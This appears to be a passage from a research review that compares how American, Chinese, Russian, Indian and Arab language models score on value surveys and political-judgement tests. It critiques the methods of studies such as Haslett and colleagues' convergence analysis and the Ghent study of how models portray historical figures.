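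The influence of reviewers is harder to assess. Dong and colleagues warn that reviewers who expect the newest models can keep sound work from being published, but they did not measure how often this happens. Yong and colleagues found that safety papers on a single language other than English were 46 per cent more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops. Conferences may have rejected such papers more often, or their authors may have preferred specialised workshops. The survey covers only published papers, so it does not show which. It also compares papers by language rather than by model developer, and a reviewer who objects to a study of GPT-4 in Hindi might not object to a study of a Russian model in English.

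Companies that audit their own models have an obvious reason to test those models most. At least five of the 14 models in Anthropic's first Petri test were Claude models. Chinese and Russian developers also test their own models. For CValues, a project led by Alibaba, specialists scored only Alibaba's ChatPLUG-13B, and GigaChat's developers ran the MERA tests on their own model. One reason MERA's *About the project* gives for an independent benchmark is that companies otherwise judge their models by their own standards and each declares its own superior.

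Company audits nevertheless explain little of the gap in the census, because only one of its eight studies, Anthropic's, came from a company testing its own models.

### The case for testing the most-used models

Some authors could defend a narrow panel on principle. If a study asks which values people encounter when they use AI, each developer should count in proportion to its use. Let $w_d$ be developer $d$'s share of all use and $v_d$ the average answer of its models. The average answer that users receive is then

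$$\bar v=\sum_d w_d\,v_d$$

On a scale from 1 to 10, a developer with 1 per cent of use can change this average by at most 0.09 points. A researcher with limited time would learn more about the average by testing ChatGPT in greater depth than by adding a model that few people use. For some questions, this argument makes a panel of American models the right choice.

The argument depends on the shares $w_d$, though, which differ between countries. A model with a negligible share of worldwide use can still be a main source of answers in its home country. To apply the argument to Russia or India, a researcher needs to know how many people there use each service. Download counts do not show where a model's users live.

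The popularity of services also changes, and providers withdraw old versions, so a panel chosen for its popularity in 2024 represents only the models people used that year. Of the ACL Anthology papers that used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, a third relied on at least one version that its provider had shut down by June 2026.

The argument also applies only to conclusions about typical users. It does not support claims about language models in general or about whether a developer's country affects its models' values. Researchers can learn more about the effect of country from a rarely used Russian model than from another popular American one, because the Russian model adds a country to the comparison.

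### Value research published in China and Russia

Some of the missing models are missing only from the studies that English-speaking researchers tend to cite. Chinese and Russian institutions have built their own tests and run domestic models on them:

| Study | Who built the test | What it covers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Alibaba, Beijing Jiaotong University | 2,100 open questions and 4,312 multiple-choice items on safety and responsibility | 9 Chinese, 1 American |
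| Huang and colleagues | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University | 2,251 prompts on fairness, safety, morality, legality and data protection | 14 Chinese, 3 American |
| Yang and colleagues | Tianjin University, Yuanhui AI | 2,895 questions on 158 values | 13 Chinese, 3 American |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Russian Presidential Academy, Institute for System Programming | About 14,000 questions on history, society, geography and politics | 7 Russian, 17 foreign |
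| Didenko and colleagues | Test reused by Skolkovo's AI laboratory | 2,953 choices between two ways of behaving | 2 Russian, plus earlier American and Chinese results |

*ABench* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of the Chinese tests, which takes its list of values from official frameworks and sociological literature. Graduate students in political theory wrote the questions, which give the model a role such as diplomat or doctor and are designed to lead it into a wrong position. Other Chinese resources include *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of rules about national, societal and personal values.

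These Chinese studies are published in English, so language does not explain why they receive little attention abroad. But Haslett and colleagues mention a 2024 test of 14 Chinese models, which is very probably Flames, one of these studies.

Researchers use the World Values Survey to find out which population a model resembles, so no answer is wrong, whereas the Chinese tests start from answers that their builders consider right. To count as "responsible" in CValues, a model must take a correct stance and offer positive guidance. For example, when the question is whether children of divorced parents are more prone to depression, CValues rates an answer that they may be as safe but irresponsible, and a more encouraging answer as responsible. Flames scores morality partly by traditional Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence.

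An American model came first in all three Chinese comparisons: ChatGPT for safety in CValues, Claude in Flames, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in ABench. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86.8 out of 100, against 60.6 for the best Chinese model. The questions contain traps, so a model can also score well by recognising a manipulative request, and the results do not show that American models hold Chinese values more firmly. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, also American, scored only 46.6 and 35.1 in ABench. The ABench judge was a Chinese model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, which was also one of the models tested, but two other Chinese judges ranked a sample of six models in the same order.

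Readers who know only English can miss Russian research, and could easily conclude that hardly anyone has studied the values of Russian models. The SLAVA paper and the Skolkovo study are both in Russian, and so is Ilyina, Vashunina and Nistratov (2026), *Интерпретация ценности «достоинство» представителями русской лингвокультуры и ИИ*, an article on how Russian speakers and AI interpret "dignity".

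SLAVA ("Sociopolitical Landscape and Value Analysis") tests values less than its name implies. More than 88 per cent of its questions come from public sources for Russia's school-leaving exam, and many ask for dates or sequences of events. However, its creators chose topics on which they believe Russia has an established position, and they give "worldview sovereignty" as an aim. *MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 21 tasks that also mainly tests ability, with some items on ethics, hate speech and harmlessness.

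The Skolkovo study is closer to a value evaluation. It uses Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The two Russian models' answers showed less preference for competition, less acceptance of unequal power and a longer-term outlook than the American and Chinese averages. On individualism, their answers formed two clusters, one individualist and one collectivist, which the researchers liken to a theory that Russian society is divided in the same way. With only two models, the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

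Indian work fits the pattern less well because BharatBench, the large Indian test, measures ability rather than values. Reading more widely would fill much of the gap for China, some of it for Russia and little for India. It still would not provide a broad comparison, because researchers in each country mostly compare domestic models with American ones. None of the three Chinese panels includes a Russian, Indian or Arab model.

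## What is lost by leaving models out, and what value surveys show

Leaving regional models out of a study matters only if they would have changed its conclusions. The most obvious risk is that the study makes a general claim about language models that is true only of models from one country. Such a claim may fail even among American models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in a user's own language with English prompts that named the same country. The native-language prompts made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, so a study that tested only one of them would have reached a general conclusion that the other contradicts.

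When all the models in a study come from one country, researchers also cannot tell whether a trait comes from shared web text or from developers' choices in post-training. Including models from elsewhere can help separate the two causes. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, added Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi to their study because Western researchers had not aligned them, and examined each model before and after post-training.

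Researchers also learn little about what regional models tell their users by testing American models. Models can give substantively different answers even when their moral ratings agree. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026), Chinese models did better than American ones on questions about traditional Chinese culture. The gap was widest on fill-in-the-blank questions and questions about the deeds of famous people.

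Finally, researchers who test only American models can miss differences in safety. *BharatBBQ* (2025), which tests for stereotypes in an Indian setting, includes two models from the Indian developer Sarvam. On Tamil questions with English instructions and no worked examples, Sarvam-1 had a stereotype score of .39 and Sarvam-M had .17. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) compares Sarvam-M with Google's Gemma 2 on a four-part fairness index. Sarvam-M scored higher on one part (46.2 against 32.5 per cent), lower on another (60 against 100) and the same on the other two.

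### The case that little is lost

These losses would matter less if regional models answered as American ones do, because a researcher who tested only American models would still reach the right general conclusion. Chinese and American models do seem to give similar answers to moral questions. The best evidence is a comparison that Haslett and colleagues published in December 2025.

Researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2) and 19 World Values Survey items on acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, in both English and Chinese. They told each model that it was Chinese, that it was American, or nothing about its nationality, and averaged 20 runs of each combination.

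The researchers compared the models with 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on the MFQ-2, and with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents on the WVS. Every model they could score resembled the Americans more than the Chinese.

To measure this lean, they calculated the cosine similarity between each participant's answers and each model's, and fitted a regression of the form

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N + \beta_2 O + \beta_3 N O + \varepsilon$$

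Here $s$ is the similarity between one participant and one model. $N$ is 0.5 for a Chinese participant and −0.5 for an American one, and $O$ takes the same values for a Chinese or American model. With this coding, $\beta_1$ is the average gap between Chinese and American participants in similarity to the models, and $\beta_3$ is how much that gap differs between Chinese and American models.

On the WVS, similarity to Chinese respondents was .30 lower on average than similarity to Americans ($\beta_1$ = −.30), a large gap on a measure that averaged about .43 across the whole experiment. The interaction, $\beta_3$, was .03. The gap for a group of models is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 O$, or −.285 for the Chinese models and −.315 for the American ones. The Chinese models' answers were therefore closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese respondents, by almost as much as the American models'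 answers were. The interaction would have had to be .60, twenty times its actual size, to close the gap for the Chinese models.

On the MFQ-2, the gap between the two nations was about .18, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on a model's origin. In both analyses, they compared Chinese participants with the models' Chinese answers and American participants with the models' English answers, so English prompts cannot explain the lean.

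The estimate for country of origin is less certain than its small margin of error suggests. The regression counts each pairing of a person with a model as an observation, so the WVS analysis has more than 77,000 observations, but they come from only 15 models. A different set of 15 models could easily produce a somewhat different interaction. The lean itself is a more reliable finding, because it appeared in every model.

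Chinese participants' MFQ-2 answers varied, and their average was slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. A model that reproduced the Chinese average exactly would therefore look slightly American on this measure. Haslett and colleagues tested for this and found that all 20 models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did. On the WVS, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese respondents, as expected.

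### What language, personas and refusals changed

Haslett and colleagues also examined how much similarity rose when the prompt language, the assigned nationality or the model's origin matched the participant's nationality:

| What matched the participant | Rise in similarity, MFQ-2 | Rise in similarity, WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | .017 | .042 |
| Nationality assigned to the model | .014 | .038 |
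| Model's country of origin | .004 | .008 |

All three effects are small and in the expected direction. A Chinese model that answers in Chinese and plays a Chinese citizen gains about .09 on the WVS, which would leave about two-thirds of the gap. This estimate is rough because refusals removed different models from the two analyses. On the MFQ-2, assigning a nationality worked slightly better in models from that country. On the WVS the pattern was reversed, and a Chinese persona raised American models' similarity to Chinese respondents slightly more than Chinese models'.

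The main WVS comparison, which assigned models no nationality, leaves out Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Ernie 4.5 because they refused items such as rating how justifiable abortion is on a ten-point scale. More models answered when given a persona, and the researchers had to leave out only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GPT-4 and Yi-34B. The main result therefore describes only models that answer such questions. If developers that train models to refuse these questions also train them differently in other ways, the missing models might have changed the result. The analysis with personas makes this less likely, since it included three of the five missing models and still found the American lean.

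### Which questions produce the lean

The researchers then removed one part of each questionnaire at a time and recalculated the similarities. On the MFQ-2, only removing Care narrowed the gap, by .056, or about a third. American participants and the models rated Care items higher than any others, whereas Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Haslett and colleagues suggest that post-training could cause the models' high Care ratings, because developers commonly train models to be harmless and the Care items describe avoiding harm.

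No single item in the WVS had as much influence. The total gap in this analysis was .278, and removing the question about homosexuality narrowed it by .028, corporal punishment by .025, casual sex by .019 and illicitly taking government benefits by .018. Chinese respondents considered homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and illicit benefits more justifiable. The models' answers were closer to those of the Americans, and Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

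"American values" is therefore too broad a description of the finding. Much of the lean comes from answers about sex, child-rearing and how much weight to give harm, and on these subjects the models resemble liberal Americans in particular. None of the 19 WVS items covers political systems, partly because the survey has no Chinese answers to some of those questions. Similar moral ratings could coexist with large differences on politics.

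### Other evidence of convergence

Several studies using other questions and models find much the same. An undated summary from the benchmark project Value Compass reports that most models match France, Britain and the United States best, followed by China. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max were not notably closer to Chinese culture than other models were. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) finds that American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese models are close to Western populations, but attributes this more to the survey method than to the training text.

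Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, set a different task. They told five American and five Chinese models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The questions came from a 24-item survey that measures Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. For each country, they calculated

$$\text{deviation ratio} = \frac{\text{the country's distance from the average of all 20}}{\text{the models' error for that country}}$$

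A higher ratio is better. The measure corrects for an advantage that countries with typical answers would otherwise have, since a model that gives middling answers for everyone will be nearly right about them. Always answering with the 20-country average would score about 1. The United States scored 1.99, well ahead of Germany in second place at 1.13. China scored 0.87, so the models portrayed Chinese people less accurately than that average would have.

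Both groups of models portrayed Americans more accurately than Chinese people. The Chinese models portrayed Americans even more accurately than the American models did, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. American models portrayed China better when prompted in Chinese and the United States better when prompted in English, while Chinese models showed the opposite pattern. However, three of the five Chinese models were different sizes of Qwen 2.5, so this reversal could be a feature of one developer's models. Like the moral stereotyping study by Zewail and colleagues, this study mainly tests models' knowledge of other people.

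Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, covering 106 models and about 95,000 WVS respondents. They converted the answers into scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, tradition and benevolence. Models of different origins clustered together, and most were farther from even the closest national population than any two populations were from each other. This supports the idea of convergence but changes how it should be described, because a model can be closer to Americans than to Chinese people and still be far from both.

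The results also vary among Chinese models. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was .536 from the average human and Tencent's Hunyuan 7B was .410, compared with a typical distance of .527 between people. DeepSeek's chat model was at .920 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 at .945, almost the same as GPT-4o at .952. A researcher who used Doubao to represent China would describe Chinese models very differently from one who used DeepSeek.

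### Why some comparisons find a national difference

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the countries where they were built. They collected 281 statements from Kialo, an online debating platform, and linked them to Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They then asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 whether they agreed with each statement. The American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", which the researchers counted as low acceptance of unequal power, and the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as American and Chinese people.

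For that comparison, however, the researchers kept only the statements on which the two groups had answered differently. This guarantees that the groups will differ, although it does not guarantee the direction. The scores for all the relevant statements give a much less orderly picture. They run from −2 to 2, higher numbers mean more of the trait, and each model answered in its home country's main language:

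| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term outlook | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

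On every dimension except individualism, the gap between the two American models is larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. The same is true of the two Chinese models. Negru and colleagues note that Qwen fits the Chinese pattern while DeepSeek often resembles the American models. With only two models per country, replacing one could reverse a result. Value Compass finds more variation between model families than within them, which suggests the developer may be a better unit of comparison than the country.

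The labels are another weakness, since the four models under test also decided which dimension each statement concerned and what agreement with it meant. Four people checked a sample and confirmed nearly 95 per cent of the links between statements and dimensions, but they disagreed with each other about many of the scores. The researchers used Google Translate for the Chinese text, and no Chinese speaker checked it.

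A difference can also come from how a model answers questions about itself. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 a questionnaire with 40 short descriptions of people. The models rated their similarity to each person from 1 to 6. Segerer expected a Chinese model to score higher on concern for other people's welfare and lower on power and achievement.

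The results supported only the prediction about power and achievement. The estimated effect was −2.08 on a logarithmic scale, so DeepSeek's odds of giving these items a higher rating were about an eighth of what its other answers would predict. The estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error running from a reduction in the odds of about 9 per cent to one of almost 100 per cent.

DeepSeek's explanations suggest a reason that has little to do with Chinese culture. On an item about impressing others, it answered that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said it had no personal wish to impress people, but it chose "a little like me" because developers and users judge its performance. The two models gave different ratings even though they described themselves in similar ways.

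These differences in how models use a rating scale also affect other comparisons. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) reports that Chinese and American models differed significantly on most cultural dimensions, and that both groups differed from people in their own countries. It treats open-ended answers as potentially more informative than ratings, because some models give consistently higher or lower numbers. Haslett and colleagues removed that tendency by standardising each model's ratings, so a model that rates everything low can stand out in a study of raw scores but not in theirs.

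The age and ability of the models also matter. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGLM2 and Ernie with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro on 472 moral choices, all in Chinese. It described the Chinese models as collectivist and less decisive, and the American ones as individualist and firm. For example, Ernie gave high priority to public safety and social order, while the American models favoured respect for individual wishes.

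Some of that indecision could reflect weaker models. When the researchers reversed the wording of a question about whether something was moral, Ernie's judgements were consistent in 53 per cent of cases and ChatGLM's in 58 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-3.5. The version of ChatGLM they tested had only 6 billion parameters.

In that study, the American models came closest to a group of 30 Chinese university students in their actual choices, but ChatGLM came closest in the ranking of moral principles that the researchers derived from those choices. The ranking left out choices that a model marked as uncertain, which made up 43 per cent of ChatGLM's choices. These results cannot show that Chinese models matched Chinese people better in 2024, and they are even weaker evidence about current models.

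Questions drawn from Chinese thought may reveal differences that international surveys miss. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) tested four models in six languages on "Chinese Social Values" and found that their preferences depended on both the model and the language. This is a reason to be cautious about convergence, because the MFQ-2 and the WVS cover only some of the values on which models might differ.

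The studies support convergence on broad moral ratings more strongly than they support a national divide. Haslett and colleagues tested more models per country than any study that found a divide, used data from real survey respondents in both countries, and used a measure that removes differences in how the scale is used. The contrary results come mostly from one or two Chinese models, older systems or selected questions. But the differences between individual developers are well supported, which is a good reason not to let one model represent a country.

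### How far the finding extends

Researchers could establish this convergence only by testing Chinese models. Before they did, it was reasonable to expect the opposite, since the Chinese government requires models to uphold socialist values. The result justifies leaving some Chinese models out of a future moral survey, but researchers need to check it again as developers change their training methods. It also does not make up for missing information about safety or the answers users receive.

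Similar evidence now exists for India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested six models built for Indian languages, including Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2, and six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. It used ten WVS questions to place the models on a map of national values, and 94 Pew survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. An average American respondent's answers were closer to Indian values than those of any of the six Indian-language models.

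Agarwal and colleagues also tried several ways of prompting the models to draw on Indian culture, but the gains were negligible. In some cases, training for India made a model's answers less Indian than those of its base model. Some of the six models were built on foreign ones, so the result is better evidence about adapting existing models than about what an Indian developer could achieve from scratch.

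The study also measured effects on users, which surveys of models cannot do. In it, 115 Indians wrote about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and drafted an email asking their boss for a holiday, with suggestions from either an Indian-language model or a general-purpose one. In these tasks, both kinds of model introduced Westernised or exoticised descriptions, so choosing the regional model did not protect users from them.

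The evidence on Arabic models is more mixed. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, the Saudi–Chinese model AceGPT-7B was not culturally close to any country in the Middle East or North Africa. *NileChat* (2025) describes a model that developers adapted for Egypt and Morocco with texts written from the viewpoint of local characters. Its answers moved closer to those of Moroccan WVS respondents on every group of questions except religious values and an index of postmaterialism. For Egypt, it improved on most groups of questions, though the Arabic models Jais and ALLaM did slightly better on some. Developers who set out to reduce a model's Western lean can therefore make some progress.

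Russia is still the largest gap of the four. Didenko and colleagues tested YandexGPT and GigaChat on Hofstede's dimensions but compared them with American and Chinese models instead of Russian survey respondents. *GYROval* (2026) measures value orientation in English and Russian but has no human sample, so it cannot show whether any model answers as Russians do. The WVS has asked Russians about the same 19 acts that Haslett and colleagues used. Putting those questions to GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russian would give a first indication of whether they answer as Russians do.

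## What political judgements show when Russian, Chinese and Arab models are included

The World Values Survey items that Haslett and colleagues used don't cover political systems, so we can infer little from the Chinese models' American-looking answers about what the same models write about the Communist Party or the war in Ukraine. Buyl and colleagues at Ghent University ran the study of political judgements with the widest range of regional models. Its 19 models include three from Russia and two from Arab countries. They first posted the study in October 2024, collected the answers for the final version that November and December, and published it in a journal in January 2026.

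### How the Ghent study works

Buyl and colleagues asked the models about historical figures rather than for political opinions, because answers to opinion questions often change with small changes in wording. They selected 3,991 people from Pantheon, a database of historical figures drawn from Wikipedia. Everyone selected was born after 1850, lived past 1920 and has a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. The selection includes every activist, political scientist and diplomat who met these conditions. Politicians and soldiers also had to pass a low popularity threshold, and people in other occupations had to pass a higher one.

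The researchers first gave each model a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and said that "someone" had written it. The model then had to choose one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", for what the writer probably thought of the person. Claude, for example, wrote that some people call Snowden a hero and others call him a traitor, and it later labelled this description "neutral".

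The researchers chose this procedure after trying alternatives on 200 of the names. Models often refused when asked directly for a moral evaluation, but did so much less often when the prompt attributed the text to an unnamed writer.

Each model answered only in the languages it officially supports. The Russian models answered in Russian and English, the Arab models in Arabic and English, and three of the four Chinese models in Chinese and English. The fourth, Qwen, answered in all six languages. This produced 307,307 descriptions with ratings. GPT-4o compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary to catch refusals and cases of mistaken identity. After this check and two smaller ones, 257,417 answers remained.

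To find patterns among so many people, the researchers had GPT-4 assign each person tags from a list of 61, based on their English Wikipedia summary. They adapted the list from the Manifesto Project, which codes political parties' programmes. Snowden's tags include support for human rights and criticism of the United States. The ratings show how favourably a model portrays people with a given tag.

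The five labels became numbers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. For each combination $r$ of a model and a language, and each tag $t$, the average rating is

$$\mu_{rt}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}s_{rp}$$

where $P_t$ is the set of people with the tag and $s_{rp}$ is the rating of person $p$. Each combination then has 61 averages. Buyl and colleagues mapped them with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which such lists of numbers differ most.

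The first direction accounts for 54.7 per cent of the variation, and the researchers interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3 per cent and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. The map therefore leaves out about a third of the variation.

### Differences between regions

Jais and Silma, the two Arab models, are at the nationalist end of the map. Google's Gemini is near the progressive end, and so is Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values. The regional averages show which kinds of people account for the differences. The row for China is based on Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, and the other rows on the study itself.

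| Developer's region | Portrayed relatively favourably | Portrayed relatively unfavourably |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | People associated with human rights, equality, minorities and peace | People associated with nationalisation and Marxism |
| Russia | People associated with nationalisation, Marxism and anti-imperialism | People involved in corruption |
| China | People with pro-China views or associated with state stability | Chinese dissidents |
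| Arab countries | People associated with centralisation or involved in corruption | People associated with human rights, equality, minorities and peace |

Russian models rated both supporters and opponents of the United States relatively favourably, which Buyl and colleagues call somewhat contradictory.

The ratings differ most between Chinese models questioned in Chinese and American models questioned in English. The people the American models rated much higher are mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much higher are mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

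Chinese models also differ from one another. Buyl and colleagues compared each of four Chinese models with the other three, all in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to people associated with economic strategy and central planning. The two also differed on whether they supported the United States and Europe or China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds its model for the Chinese market, while Alibaba wants Qwen to beat Western models in international rankings.

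That is plausible, but the researchers queried Wenxiaoyan through Baidu's own service and Qwen through Together AI, an American hosting company. Some of the difference could come from what Baidu's service adds to the model.

The American models also differed from one another. Gemini portrayed people associated with progressive causes more favourably, while xAI's Grok did so for people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. If models reflect their creators, they may reflect the company that built them as much as its country.

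### Do models reflect their creators' ideology?

The answer in the paper's title is yes, but in the text Buyl and colleagues write that they did not try to identify the causes of the differences, because most developers disclose too little about how they built their models. Co-author Tijl De Bie told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter at the scale on which people will use the models.

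The Arab result is the most striking but has the weakest evidence behind it. It comes from only two fairly small models, and less capable models could produce much the same pattern without any political leaning. Suppose most models' ratings average .9 for human rights campaigners and .5 for people involved in corruption. A model that is bad at judging the tone of a text might average .7 for both. Compared with the others, it would look hostile to human rights and tolerant of corruption, which is how the Arab models look in the study. Small size alone does not put a model near the nationalist end of the map, since Teuken has only 7 billion parameters and is near the other end. The ratings are public, so researchers could check how much those from Jais and Silma vary from person to person.

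The Arab models also affect how the other regions appear. For each tag, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the four regions' average score from each region's score. If the Arab models averaged .40 on a tag and each of the other regions .60, the overall average would be .55. The Western, Russian and Chinese models would each be .05 above it, and would appear to favour people with that tag only because the Arab models scored lower. This calculation could partly explain why Western models stand out for favourable portrayals on the same topics on which the Arab models are unfavourable.

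Another problem is that every model rated its own descriptions. A model that writes a flattering text and labels it "neutral" gets the same score as one that writes a neutral text and labels it correctly. Buyl and colleagues considered having one model judge all the texts, but its politics would have influenced every score. Having every model judge every text would have cost too much. Several judges could still rate a sample, which would show how much of each region's result comes from the writing and how much from the rating.

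Language is harder to rule out as an explanation. About half of the Russian models' answers are in Russian, while several of the Western models answered in French and Spanish but not in Russian. The differences between regions largely match those between languages. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. So some of the gap between Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English would probably appear even if the same developer had made both groups. Separating the effect of language from that of a model's origin requires asking the same models in several languages.

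### Evidence from before and after post-training

If political leanings come from training text, a model should already have them before post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested this on seven pairs of open-weight models. Each pair consisted of a model straight from pre-training and the chat model that the same developer made from it. Four pairs were Chinese, two American and one French, and all the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

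The test used short invented incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The researchers put different pairs of countries into the story, asked which had acted more justifiably, and measured the probability the model gave each answer. They also asked which had acted less justifiably. Their main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually gave consistent answers.

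Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China. Afterwards it favoured China by 2.91 in log-odds, or about 18 to 1. All three Western chat models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI.

This is good evidence that post-training changed Qwen, but weaker evidence about Chinese developers in general, because only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. With seven pairs, a split of six to one could be chance (p = .125). Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the earlier models may have had leanings that multiple-choice questions did not bring out. Their title therefore goes further than their results, which do not refute Waight and colleagues, who changed a model's answers by training it further on state media. Training text and post-training can plausibly both affect a model's answers.

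### Taking sides in historical disputes

The Russian model GigaChat-Max gave less predictable results in a June 2025 study. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested it alongside GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 72B on 109 events from 55 conflicts, most of them between the eighteenth and early twenty-first centuries. Each event set two of four countries against each other: the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. Most of the researchers work at Russian institutions, and one lists an affiliation with Sber AI, part of the group that develops GigaChat.

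For each event, the model received a neutral description and two statements, one from each country's viewpoint. On the Greek Civil War, for instance, the American statement calls support for the Greek government a defence of democracy, and the Soviet one calls it interference in Greek affairs. The model had to decide whether the first statement was correct, the second was correct, both were wrong or both were equally correct. In the basic version, the statements had no country labels.

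The table gives the percentage of events in which each model chose the American statement, then the percentage in which it chose the opponent's. In the remaining answers, the model treated both statements alike.

| Model | US–USSR, in English | US–USSR, in Russian | US–China, in English | US–China, in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 – 16 | 64 – 36 | 79 – 21 | 43 – 57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 – 16 | 16 – 28 | 29 – 21 | 36 – 7 |
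| Qwen2.5 72B | 52 – 12 | 28 – 16 | 29 – 21 | 14 – 21 |
| GigaChat-Max | 64 – 28 | 48 – 36 | 71 – 14 | 29 – 43 |

In English, every model chose the American statement more often than the opponent's in both kinds of dispute. GigaChat, a Russian model, did so far more often than Llama, an American one, although Llama called both statements equally correct about half the time. In disputes between the Soviet Union and China, GigaChat chose the Chinese statement 45 per cent of the time and the Soviet one 21 per cent. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models simply reflected their creators.

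The models showed a slight sign of the expected pattern when the researchers gave them one statement at a time and asked whether it was correct. GigaChat accepted 67 per cent of the Soviet statements, compared with 63 per cent for both Qwen and Llama and 26 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. But GigaChat also accepted 90 per cent of the American statements.

Prompt language seems to have made more difference than Salnikov and colleagues conclude. They call its effect marginal, but in seven of the eight comparisons in the table, the American share is lower in Russian than in English. On the 14 disputes between the United States and China, GigaChat favoured the American side ten times in English and four times in Russian. In French, Qwen and Llama called both statements equally correct in 13 of those disputes, up from six in English. The samples are small, and the researchers translated the prompts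 with Google Translate, so differences in wording could explain some of the change.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Asking for an unbiased answer changed little. On disputes with China, GPT-4o-mini's American share rose from 81 to 83 per cent over three runs, and GigaChat's fell from 71 to 67. Naming the country behind each statement had a much larger effect on GigaChat and removed its apparent preference for the United States. Its American share fell to 14 per cent, and the share of cases in which it called the statements equally correct rose from 14 to 62 per cent.

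When the researchers swapped the labels, so that each statement carried the wrong country's name, Llama rejected both statements in 76 per cent of cases, Qwen in 67 per cent and GigaChat in 14 per cent. Llama and Qwen may have detected the mismatch more often than GigaChat. When the prompt told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four chose China's statement in at least 93 per cent of its disputes with the United States. This instruction almost dictates the answer, so the result mainly shows that the models can identify the Chinese position and follow the instruction.

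Two features of the test limit what it can show about national loyalty. First, the countries' statements may not be equally persuasive. Salnikov and colleagues wrote some of them with the help of Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini, and a model may choose the American statement because it is more accurate or better argued. Second, the test asks about the Soviet Union, and a Russian developer that avoids criticism of the present government would not necessarily defend Soviet policy.

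### Present-day questions for GigaChat 3 and Qwen3

The informal comparison of GigaChat 3 and Qwen mentioned earlier covers current politics. Claude wrote 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine, and 21 that are sensitive in China. GigaChat 3 answered the Russian set and Qwen3 the Chinese set, each in English and in its home language. GPT-4o answered both sets as a baseline. Claude then counted the answers that leaned towards the Russian side or the Chinese Communist Party.

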